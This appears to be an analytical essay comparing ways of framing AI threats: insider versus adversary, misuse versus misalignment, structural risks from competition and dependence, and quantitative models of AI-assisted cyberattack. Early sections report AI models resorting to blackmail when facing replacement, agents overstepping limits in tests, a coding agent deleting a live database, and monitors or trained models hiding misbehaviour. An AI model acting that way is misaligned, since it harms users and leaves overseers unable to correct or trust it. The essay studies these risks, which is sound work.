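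Deterrence is poorly suited to a misaligned AI. CISA attributes deliberate insider attacks to personal gain or grievance, and a person with either motive may hold back for fear of dismissal or prison. In Global Security Mag's *Are AI agents the next insider threat?*, Kevin Surace, head of the security firm TokenCore, compares agents to interns with "root access" (unrestricted control of a computer) and "no fear of HR". A threat might even backfire, since the prospect of replacement was one of the conditions under which models in Anthropic's study resorted to blackmail.

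Deterrence gives a person a reason to hold back, whereas training a model to stop doing something changes the model itself. Shah and colleagues warn that training a model on warnings from its monitoring system may teach it to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

Another difference is that copies of one AI model can all fail together. Suppose 1,000 clinics each employ a clerk, and each clerk independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against the clinic this year. The expected number of betrayals is one, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million. Now suppose the clinics replace their clerks with copies of one AI model, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that makes every copy fail this year. The expected number of failures is still one, but there is a 999 in 1,000 chance of no failures and a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 clinics are affected,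 with none left to take the patients.

Real copies are less uniform than this, because they receive different instructions and information. In the British institute's tests, for instance, agents overstepped their limits in only a small minority of runs. A shared flaw may also be easier to repair, since one corrected model can replace every copy. But Shah and colleagues recognise that a shared flaw is a serious problem when one AI system monitors another, because the monitor may also be misaligned and fail to report what it detects.

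### Planning against capability

Defence planners have an old rule that when they don't know a rival's intent, they should plan against what the rival can do. Capability is easier to observe than intent and slower to change, because a government can change its mind overnight but usually needs years to build an army.

Some AI researchers follow the same rule when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares an example safety case for a company called RobotCorp with guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. According to that guidance, an insider needs capability, opportunity and motivation to act maliciously. The RobotCorp case examines the first two but contains little about motivation. It assumes that the AI is misaligned and argues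 that the company could detect or recover from any harmful action.

A company that treats the model as an adversary doesn't have to settle what the model is aiming at, which nobody can yet do reliably. The same defences can also help against other causes of harm. If an agent cannot change a patient's drug dose without a nurse's approval, the patient has some protection whether the agent is misaligned, confused or controlled by a criminal.

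Assuming the worst about intent is less helpful for ranking threats. Suppose assessors score a model's capability at 8 out of 10 but know nothing about its intent. Singer's formula multiplies the two, so the threat could score anywhere from 0 to 80. If they assume the worst and set intent at 10, the model scores 80, while a criminal gang with a capability of 5 and a known intent of 9 scores 45. The model then ranks far above the gang, even though only the gang is known to intend harm.

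Every other model with a capability of 8 also scores 80, including one that has behaved well for years, because the rule ranks models by capability alone. Any sufficiently capable model therefore becomes a candidate threat. The rule also treats it as certain that a model will act against its operators. If the real chance is 1 in 1,000, this inflates the expected harm a thousandfold.

Hospitals don't apply the rule to their own staff. Almost any nurse could poison a patient, but managers know from long experience that hardly any would. Developers have no such record for AI models, and they often replace a model before it can build one. AI capabilities also change fast, unlike an army's, so an assessment of them may soon be out of date.

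Planning against capability can be reassuring when a model is weak. If the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried, its intent doesn't matter. Shah and colleagues call this an inability argument. They thought it was appropriate for models in early 2025 but might soon stop applying, and the real break-ins of 2026 have made it harder to make about hacking. As models become more capable, the argument will cover fewer of them, so more will count as potential threats even if none behaves worse than before.

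A security team can still separate equally capable models by opportunity. A model that can change drug orders at 50 hospitals should rank above an equally capable one that only summarises published research. Ryan McCurdy of the software company Liquibase argues in Global Security Mag that a compromised agent and a well-behaved one should face the same controls before either can change a live system. The rule is therefore a good guide to which permissions an agent should have, but a poor guide to whether a hospital should worry more about its AI system or about extortionists.

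### Blame and confusion

Critics of adversary language object that it attributes purposes to software. After the British tests, Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, argued that such phrases suit AI companies, because humans seem less responsible if the public believes that agents act on their own. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks this language makes AI systems harder to control. Seth said the agents in Anthropic's case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, uses the term "accountability laundering" for the way designers, deployers, business customers and users can each blame someone else.

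Hou, Hao and colleagues tested part of this objection in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They asked Americans to read articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some participants read versions that described the systems in human terms, such as "how they think", and others read versions that did not. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the company and the AI system by responsibility for various harms.

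Describing AI in humanlike terms had little or no immediate effect on whom participants blamed. A separate group read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI and afterward had a more negative view of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single session could change some opinions. The study, which had 815 participants in all, weakens the claim that a humanlike description quickly shifts blame onto the machine. As Hou and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show what effect years of headlines about rogue agents might have.

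Calling a misaligned AI an "insider" need not excuse the people who deployed it. When a clerk steals from a patient, people ask why the hospital hired him and gave him the keys. They can also ask why a company gave an AI agent access to its customers' records. "Adversary" is more misleading about who is responsible, because it suggests a separate party who forced a way in.

Treating the AI as an adversary also fits badly when a failure results from confusion. In OWASP's example of a rogue agent, Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a customer's live database in 2025 despite being told to change nothing. If the agent had lost track of the instruction, a better memory or a locked database would address the cause. If it had been pursuing an aim of its own, a better memory might only have made it more effective, though the lock would still have helped.

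Most human insiders who cause security incidents aren't hostile either. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* cites a Ponemon report that attributes 53 per cent of insider incidents to negligence or error, 20 per cent to compromised or manipulated employees, and 27 per cent to malice. Even with people, investigators often struggle to tell error, compromise and malice apart. Rex Booth, head of security at SailPoint, told SecureWorld that this is "incredibly difficult" when someone is using legitimate credentials.

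This objection applies less to the insider analogy than to the adversary label, because CISA's definition of an insider threat already includes careless and accidental harm. But people who use the analogy don't always include such harm. Delaney and colleagues restrict their guide to intentional or goal-directed risks and leave out cases where a model writes faulty code because the task is too hard for it. A company could follow the guide closely and report convincingly on deliberate sabotage without mentioning a coding error that would delete the same files.

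### Ngo's proposal to drop the distinction

Both sides of this argument divide threats into misuse and misalignment. Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, proposed that researchers drop this division in a talk called *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. As AI systems become agents, a criminal who misuses one will tell it to carry out a task by itself. From then on, the attack looks much like one that a misaligned agent started on its own.

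He thinks the technical work also overlaps. A company that monitors its users for misuse needs many of the same tools to monitor its models. Finding a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted in a model is a similar problem to finding out whether a model will stop behaving well in some unusual situation.

Ngo considers an actor's size and position more important for governments than whether it is human. If terrorists are the main biological threat, restricting access to powerful models looks sensible. If the threat is a state's weapons programme, the state will have such models anyway, and releasing them openly might help defenders. Likewise, a misaligned model on an isolated server is a very different problem from one that an army uses throughout its operations.

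He would replace the two categories with one, the "misaligned coalition", meaning a group of humans and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations would qualify, and defenders would usually not need to know whether people or AIs were in charge. The definition includes the chief executive who turns a company's best model against its regulators, while a list of outside attackers would omit him. The triage system that puts quick cases ahead of sicker patients falls outside the definition because nobody in that hospital is trying to seize power.

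Knowing who started the harm also matters for preventing the next attempt. Police can arrest a criminal who misuses a model, while a developer has to retrain or withdraw a misaligned model. The remedies can conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle alignment need not do so. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is less likely to act against its user but more useful to a user who wants to cause harm. A developer who counted misuse and misalignment as one threat could record the lower risk of misalignment as progress and overlook the higher risk of misuse.

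## The case that some AI harms come from competition and dependence

Ngo's misaligned coalition is trying to seize power, so defenders still have someone to stop. Some researchers think many of the largest harms from AI could occur without any such group. Competition can push careful people to take risks they would rather avoid, and people can come to depend on systems they no longer control.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that analysts who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse tend to overlook competition and dependence as causes of harm. One of their examples is a self-driving Uber's fatal crash in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers worried that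 an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

Nobody at Uber wanted to hurt anyone, so an analyst looking for misuse would find none. An analyst who treated the crash purely as an accident might recommend a better camera. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both would examine only the last step in a chain of causes. They want analysts to also examine structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. They suggest that after an avalanche, similarly, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide.

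Technology can do this kind of harm even when it works as intended. According to a well-known account of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a huge war. AI might have a similar effect if it helped one state track another's missile submarines. The second state, afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve any AI weapons.

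The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also has a third category, "systemic risks", alongside malicious use and malfunctions. This category covers effects on jobs and human autonomy.

### Why two careful companies might both skip a safety test

Two hypothetical companies, North and South, are about to release similar AI models in a market worth $10 billion. Each can spend three months on safety tests or skip them. If both make the same choice, they share the market equally. If only one skips the tests, it releases first and takes $8 billion, leaving $2 billion for the other. But each company that skips the tests creates a 20 per cent chance of a serious accident that would cost each company $10 billion in lost business, an expected loss of $2 billion each.

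The table shows what the companies can expect to gain, in billions of dollars, with North's figure first.

| | South tests | South skips |
|---|---|---|
| **North tests** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **North skips** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If South tests, North expects $6 billion if it skips and $5 billion if it tests. If South skips, North expects $1 billion if it skips and nothing if it tests. North does better by skipping in either case, and so does South. Both therefore skip and expect $1 billion each, although they could have expected $5 billion each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

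A more cautious chief executive at North would only partly solve the problem. The expected loss from accidents would halve, but North would expect to earn nothing, and its investors might soon replace her. In a market with ten such companies, one cautious executive would make even less difference. A law that fined companies more than $1 billion for skipping the tests would work better, because each company would then do better by testing, regardless of what the other did.

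The result depends on how much each company expects to lose. If each skipped set of tests cost each company an expected $4 billion instead of $2 billion, both would choose to test even without a law. But they would count only their own losses, so if most of the damage fell on the public, they could keep skipping tests even when the total harm was enormous.

Governments can't fine one another in this way. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) describes the second race as a prisoner's dilemma over military AI, in which both countries would be safer if both held back, but each speeds up for fear of the other.

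### Handing over decisions until people can't take them back

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. It gives more weight to a less visible reason, that companies and states need people's work.

About 60 per cent of US national income goes to workers, and their wages fund much of consumer spending. A government that relies on workers' taxes has a reason to educate them, and it can't push its police and soldiers too far because they may refuse orders. States that live mainly on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could make every state less dependent on its citizens, and so less responsive to them.

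Companies could begin handing decisions to AI with ordinary tasks such as ordering a supermarket's stock. Managers at one chain use an AI system to suggest orders, and check each suggestion. A rival chain lets its system order directly, so it reacts to changes in demand within minutes and pays fewer managers. The first chain drops its checks to keep up. Young people see no future in the job and stop training for it. Ten years later, the chain can't take the decisions back because there are no trained managers left to hire, and it would lose money to its rivals if it tried.

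Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressures in government and culture, and think each change would make the next harder to resist. As people earn less from work, they pay less tax and have less to spend, so politicians and companies have less reason to please them. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby against limits on it. Even a sensible remedy, such as state support for everyone who had lost a job, could backfire, because it would give the state power over citizens whose taxes it no longer needed.

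All the AI systems involved might do exactly what their operators asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each system with its designer's intentions would not be enough. The loss could be permanent, because people would no longer have the income, skills and political influence to reverse it. In the worst case, they would be unable to afford basic necessities in an economy that mostly served machines.

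Ordinary threat models include an adversary, but this scenario has none. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. Some security specialists still rank the danger highly, with 39 per cent of IST's respondents putting humans ceding agency to AI among their top three threats.

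Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that their scenario leaves out conflict and resistance. Voters might demand limits on automation long before they lost the power to impose them, and the expectation of powerful AI alone might start a mass movement against it.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise. They reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that countries that held back would fall behind. Jedlička's objection still weakens the claim that present trends lead to disempowerment by default, but it is only partly reassuring, because Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

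### The security dilemma

Military rivals face similar pressure to hand decisions to faster machines. National-security scholars have long had a theory of how such rivalry can cause unintended harm. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. A householder can put bars on her windows without threatening her neighbours, but when Britain built a navy large enough to protect its shipping, it could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

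This can happen even when neither side wants to gain at the other's expense. If customers in the example of the two companies distrusted untested models, a company that skipped the tests while its rival ran them would win $6 billion of business instead of $8 billion. It could expect to keep $4 billion after the cost of accidents, so both companies would prefer that they both test. But a company that tested while its rival skipped could still expect nothing.

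If North thinks there is a probability p that South will test, its expected gains are:

testing: 5p

skipping: 4p + (1 − p)

Testing is the better choice for a company only if the other company is more than 50% likely to test too. Two companies that both want to be careful may therefore skip the tests because each doubts the other. Jervis calls this kind of situation a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

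Officials can also forget that restraint is possible. A 1903 British army memo considered what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It favoured building. Jervis points out that the memo never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. An official who asks only whether the United States or China will be first to build the most powerful AI overlooks the same possibility.

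Another error is to treat a rival's fear as evidence of guilt. At the Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty, Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need to fear, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. By that reasoning, anyone who objected to the treaty was probably planning an attack.

Singer's formula shows how such reasoning can make a rival look more dangerous. Suppose American officials score China's capability at 5 and its intent at 2, for a perceived threat of 10. The United States then builds an AI system to protect its networks, and China protests and builds one too. If the officials raise their estimates of China's capability to 7 and, because of the protest, of its intent to 4, the perceived threat rises to 28, although neither country's aims have changed.

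In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis also argues that the problem is less severe when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. AI tools for cybersecurity seem to fail the second condition, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can usually find them in a rival's. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that if AI also favours attackers, as many analysts expect, states will have more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins.

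### When speed looks like safety

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, warned that military superiority is not the same as security. He expected complex and opaque new technologies, including AI, to produce accidents, sabotage and unforeseen interactions. He predicted that the American national security establishment would, on a number of occasions, "lose control of what it creates".

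Danzig accepted that superior weapons help deter attacks, though they do not prevent accidents. Rivals also tend to copy a new technology soon after it appears, and some may spend less on safety. He had little faith in "humans in the loop", the practice of having a person supervise or approve what the machine does. He wanted the Pentagon to plan for accidents, design systems that people could recover after a failure, and work with America's opponents on reporting and shared controls.

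Ranking threats by adversary can obscure the danger Danzig described. Suppose an army can deploy a new AI system now or after three months of tests. The tests would cut the chance of a disastrous failure from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, but the delay would raise the chance of a disastrous attack by a rival from 5 per cent to 6 per cent.

An adviser who considers only the rival will recommend skipping the tests, because testing increases the risk of attack. One who adds the two risks will recommend testing, because it lowers the total from 15 per cent to 10 per cent. Both advisers may have judged the rival correctly. If waiting raised the risk of attack to 15 per cent, skipping the tests would be better even after counting both risks.

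The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy on 9 January. In it, the Secretary of War wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release. He told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and to judge trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in statute.

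The published memo contains no estimate of either risk, so outsiders can't check the comparison. The comparison may be correct for a model that drafts routine letters, since mistakes in those would usually do little damage. But the strategy also includes AI agents for managing battles, and their tasks extend to "kill chain execution", the steps a military takes to find and strike a target. An error in those steps could kill the wrong people before anyone noticed it.

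The US Navy has since adopted the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Daily users of the military's GenAI.mil service rose from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. If staff come to rely on the service for their work, commanders will find it harder to switch off when a fault appears.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Pentagon for measuring success by how fast it adopts technology while ignoring reliability. This criticism is somewhat unfair, because the department also plans to measure how AI affects its missions. But the monthly reports on its seven leading projects are to focus on speed of deployment and length of operational cycles.

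People who put adversaries first can still favour caution over speed. IST's respondents worried most about misuse, yet they preferred a balance between speed and safety that leaned towards caution. In their foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, recommended building the capacity to test AI systems instead of putting more resources into the capability race. Fear of an adversary can also be a reason for delay, as when a company holds back a model until it can protect the weights from theft.

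### The danger of falling behind

Supporters of a faster military programme reply that a weaker country may lose a war. They can point to the precision weapons, stealth aircraft and sensors that the United States developed in the 1970s and 1980s. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* credits this technology with the rapid victory over Iraqi forces in 1991, after a 100-hour ground war. Danzig, too, has since urged the Pentagon to move faster on AI. He said in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the Pentagon didn't need a wake-up call but needed "to get out of bed". His two positions are compatible if the military adopts AI quickly and prepares for it to fail.

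Much of the disagreement is about how harmful it would be to fall behind. Jervis describes the same dispute over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was strong enough to survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that China could quickly overtake the United States in AI if the United States slowed down. Even a short delay for tests might be very dangerous if China could turn a lead of a few months into a lasting military advantage, but the United States could more safely spend time on tests if it could catch up afterwards.

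NIPP (2026), a US think tank that favours a strong nuclear deterrent, argues that China wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the rules. In either version of the company example, North should skip the tests if it is sure that South will skip them. NIPP cites Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. These examples show that states sometimes cheat, but are weaker evidence about what China would do.

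Jervis acknowledges that trusting an aggressor is dangerous. Before the Second World War, British leaders treated Hitler's grievances as limited and partly legitimate, and their attempt to avoid unnecessary conflict helped to destroy Europe. When both sides would cooperate if they trusted each other, Jervis recommends inspections, or dividing a large bargain into small steps so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Inspections may be harder to arrange for AI than for missiles, because satellites can't detect a skipped safety test.

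Fear of losing can also make a small advantage look essential. An article in Lawfare accepts that American superiority in AI has some benefits, but argues that talk of a race leads officials to stop weighing them against the drawbacks. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) concluded that military spending on AI was nowhere near large enough to count as an arms race. That judgement is now old, and the Department of War itself uses the term "AI arms race". Leaders who believe they are in a race may act as if they are, regardless of how much they spend.

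### Testing structural claims and assigning responsibility

It is hard to prove that structural conditions such as competition caused a particular harm. Historians still debate how much the railways contributed to the First World War. The Uber crash was easier to explain because investigators could establish that engineers had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking and learn why.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of gradual disempowerment, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. These could show whether people are becoming more dependent on AI. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to distinguish useful help from a harmful loss of influence, or when that loss becomes critical. For example, a supermarket that lets AI place more of its orders might be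 moving towards disempowerment or just managing its stock better.

Structural harm is also hard to rank alongside misuse and accidents. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, concedes that a separate category for structural risk would have vague boundaries. If North's untested model caused a disaster, investigators would probably record an accident, even though competition had led the company to skip the tests. Listing the disaster under both accidents and competition would count the same harm twice. Analysts could avoid this by treating competition as a factor that makes accidents and misuse more likely.

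Some researchers worry that calling a harm "structural" excuses people from blame. In the comments on *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah wrote that the word suggests "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". He noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of the Uber crash includes the engineers who switched off the brake, the managers and competitors who gave them a reason to do it, and the lawmakers who could have changed those incentives. Accepting this account doesn't require excusing the engineers. No one has lawmakers' authority over states, so governments would have to agree on limits themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as cases where governments did so, at least for a while.

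## Whether capability and intent yield reliable estimates

A minister dividing a budget between stopping hackers and preventing accidents needs estimates accurate enough to show which would do more harm. Security specialists can estimate the harm from attacks by putting numbers on an attacker's capability and intent and on the damage a successful attack would do. But those numbers may be wrong, and attackers may change their plans once defenders act on the estimates.

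### Nine models of AI-enabled cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., December 2025) was one of the first systematic attempts to quantify how much AI helps attackers. It presents nine models of cyberattacks, each combining a method, a type of target and an attacker from one of RAND's five classes. In one model amateurs send phishing emails, in another a crime syndicate holds a small company's data to ransom, and in the last a leading state spies on targets such as government offices and defence firms.

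The researchers left out attacks for which they expected AI to make no real difference. That saved effort, but the nine models therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI helps attackers in general.

Each model estimates the damage in an average year by multiplying four numbers:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × loss per success

The first two numbers correspond to threat in the homeland-security formula, the third to vulnerability and the fourth to consequence. Intent has no number of its own. The researchers infer it from the type of attacker and attack, so it affects the estimate through how many people try and how often. Those figures are hard to estimate for attacks that nobody has yet attempted. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. If there are no such attackers today,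 multiplying their number by any factor for AI help still gives zero.

To estimate the probability of success, the researchers break each attack into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 aims. A ransomware gang might have to get into a company's network, run its own program there, gain wider permissions, reach the important machines, copy the files and encrypt them. The models assume that the attack fails if any required step fails:

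P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

The models treat each step as either a complete success or a failure, even though a gang that copied half the files before someone noticed would still have something to sell.

The researchers based their estimates for a world without useful AI on figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the trade press. They then asked how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI system of a given skill, measured with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, with difficulty judged by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For example, an expert might have to estimate how many syndicates would attack small companies if AI could solve a particular puzzle and every easier one.

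Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists invited answered these questions in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts see and discuss each other's answers before revising their own. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between them. A single model required 50 of these answers from each person in each round, so the human experts covered only the model of a ransomware attack on small companies. For the other eight models, the researchers had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary specialists with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

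To combine the estimates, a computer repeated the same calculation many times: it picked an expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. The spread of the results reflects how uncertain the experts were but does not show whether they were right.

### Results and uncertainty

In seven of the nine models, expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. Phishing by amateurs increased most, because AI could already collect information about victims and write convincing messages to them. Losses would be significantly higher still if AI could solve every task in both benchmarks.

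No single input explained the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor, partly because the simulated experts thought attacking more often would attract the police. AI also didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, which partly conflicts with the common fear in IST's survey that AI mainly lowers the barrier to entry.

In the other two models, which covered espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the best AI of the time seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that it might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data. Suppose 95 ransoms in 100 are $1 million and the other five are $50 million, so the average is $3.45 million. An estimator who considers only ransoms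 between $0.8 million and $1.4 million will put the average near $1.1 million, about two-thirds lower, without any reason to think ransoms have shrunk.

The researchers could compare the simulated experts with real ones on the small-company ransomware model. Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the loss from an attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. When the researchers combined all the inputs, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were much higher than Claude's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

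Claude disagreed with the human experts more about quantities than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Its error therefore probably differs among the nine attacks and could easily change their ranking, which would be unaffected if its estimates were too low by the same proportion in every model.

The human experts may also have been wrong. A few very high outcomes pulled their average above the range containing the middle half of outcomes. Some experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as might be expected, but for one of them the correlation between disagreement and width was only 0.08. Another expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

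Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities. Even that seems optimistic while eight of the nine models depend on simulated experts. Their better argument for publishing is that critics can explain why a particular number is wrong much more easily than why a label such as "high risk" is wrong.

### Which input matters most

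An example with invented numbers shows how errors spread through the calculation. Suppose 50 gangs each attack four companies a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million:

50 × 4 × 5% × $2 million = $20 million a year

Now suppose AI attracts 30 more gangs, doubles the number of attempts per gang and doubles the success rate:

80 × 8 × 10% × $2 million = $128 million a year

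The expected loss is 6.4 times as high, although no input has more than doubled. Murray and colleagues divide such an increase among its causes by comparing the logarithms of the changes. The number of gangs grew by a factor of 1.6, and log 1.6 is about 25 per cent of log 6.4, so the extra gangs account for a quarter of the increase. More attempts and a higher success rate account for about 37 per cent each.

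An error of a given percentage has the same effect in any of the four inputs. If there are 40 gangs instead of 80, the result falls to $64 million, as it does if the success rate is 5 per cent instead of 10. The input analysts know least about therefore matters most. The table changes one input at a time, again with invented ranges.

| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Annual loss over that range |
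|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 80 | 60 to 120 | $96 million to $192 million |
| Attempts per attacker | 8 | 4 to 16 | $64 million to $256 million |
| Probability of success | 10% | 5% to 15% | $64 million to $192 million |
| Loss per success | $2 million | $0.5 million to $20 million | $32 million to $1.28 billion |

Loss has the widest range here because a single attack can cause enormous damage. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI describes the NotPetya attack as potentially the costliest in history, at $10 billion. If one successful attack in 1,000 cost that much, the average loss would be about $12 million instead of $2 million. With 64 successful attacks a year, the annual total would be about $768 million, but about 94 per cent of years would pass without an attack that large. An analyst with ten years of records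 could therefore easily conclude that the average loss was $2 million.

Murray and colleagues recognise this weakness. They asked experts to estimate averages, and people find it hard to allow for rare catastrophes when doing so. In their models no single input accounted for most of the uncertainty, although the human experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities.

Small errors in estimating each step of an attack can also compound into a large error in the overall success rate. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 74 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 5 per cent of the time. At 79 per cent per step, it succeeds about 9.5 per cent of the time. Few specialists could tell these two rates apart for any one step, but the difference nearly doubles the attack's chance of success.

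### An attacker who changes targets

Even with better data, multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence would face an older objection. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that the formula ignores the connections between its terms. An intelligent attacker considers how well a target is protected before choosing it, so the threat depends partly on the defence.

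The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Cox. An attacker will make one attack this year, on either company A or company B. Losses are in millions of dollars.

| | Company A | Company B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of attack | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Vulnerability | 0.9 | 0.5 | |
| Loss if the attack succeeds | 50 | 100 | |
| Expected loss | 9 | 40 | 49 |

Company B ranks first, so the government pays for better security there and cuts B's vulnerability to 0.1. B's expected loss falls from $40 million to $8 million, and the total would fall from $49 million to $17 million if the attacker's chance of choosing each company stayed the same. But the attacker notices the new security and chooses A instead, so the expected loss is now 1 × 0.9 × $50 million, or $45 million. The government has reduced the expected loss by $4 million instead of the $32 million it expected.

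The error was to assume that the attack probabilities would stay at 0.2 and 0.8. Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence that gives the defender the best result after that response. In the example, the government could afford to reduce vulnerability by 0.4. Suppose it can divide that reduction between the companies at the same cost. If it reduces A's vulnerability to 0.67 and B's to 0.33, the expected loss is about $33 million whichever company the attacker chooses. Any other division makes one company a better target because the expected loss from attacking it is higher.

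The original formula would never produce this division. It treats the probabilities as fixed, so each unit of protection seems eight times as valuable at B (0.8 × 100) as at A (0.2 × 50), and all the money goes to B.

How much this objection matters depends on what the attacker wants. A ransomware gang will take money from almost any company, so it can easily switch targets. A foreign intelligence service that wants one laboratory's model weights gains little by breaking into an unrelated business, so protecting the laboratory may remove most of the risk the formula predicts. Analysts therefore need to know whether the attacker would accept another target, which a score for the strength of its intent does not measure.

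The National Research Council accepted much of this criticism in its 2010 review. It approved of the three terms as a framework but concluded that multiplying them was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because the terms aren't independent and a choice that affects one can change the others. Analysts can partly allow for this by estimating each term for given values of the others, but the reviewers thought even this could not represent the feedback simply.

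The same multiplication works much better for natural disasters. Engineers used it to forecast floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century, and they can check such forecasts against long records. Even so, the reviewers noted that well-established risk assessments are commonly uncertain by a factor of three to ten, or more. Estimates of attacks rely on weaker data and involve an opponent who reacts, so they are unlikely to be more accurate.

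Some officials presented their results with far more confidence. In one example with invented data for central Chicago, a security index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after improvements, and officials described this as a 31.06 per cent decrease in vulnerability. The reviewers pointed out that if each score could be wrong by 20 per cent, the true scores might be 63 before the improvements and 55 after, which would mean security had become worse.

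The Federal Emergency Management Agency instead dealt with its uncertainty about attackers by halving the weight of threat for some grants, from 0.20 to 0.10. It wanted its priorities to depend less on assumptions about what terrorists might do. This made the ranking more stable, but it also gave less weight to what threat assessment is supposed to measure.

### What the attacker knows

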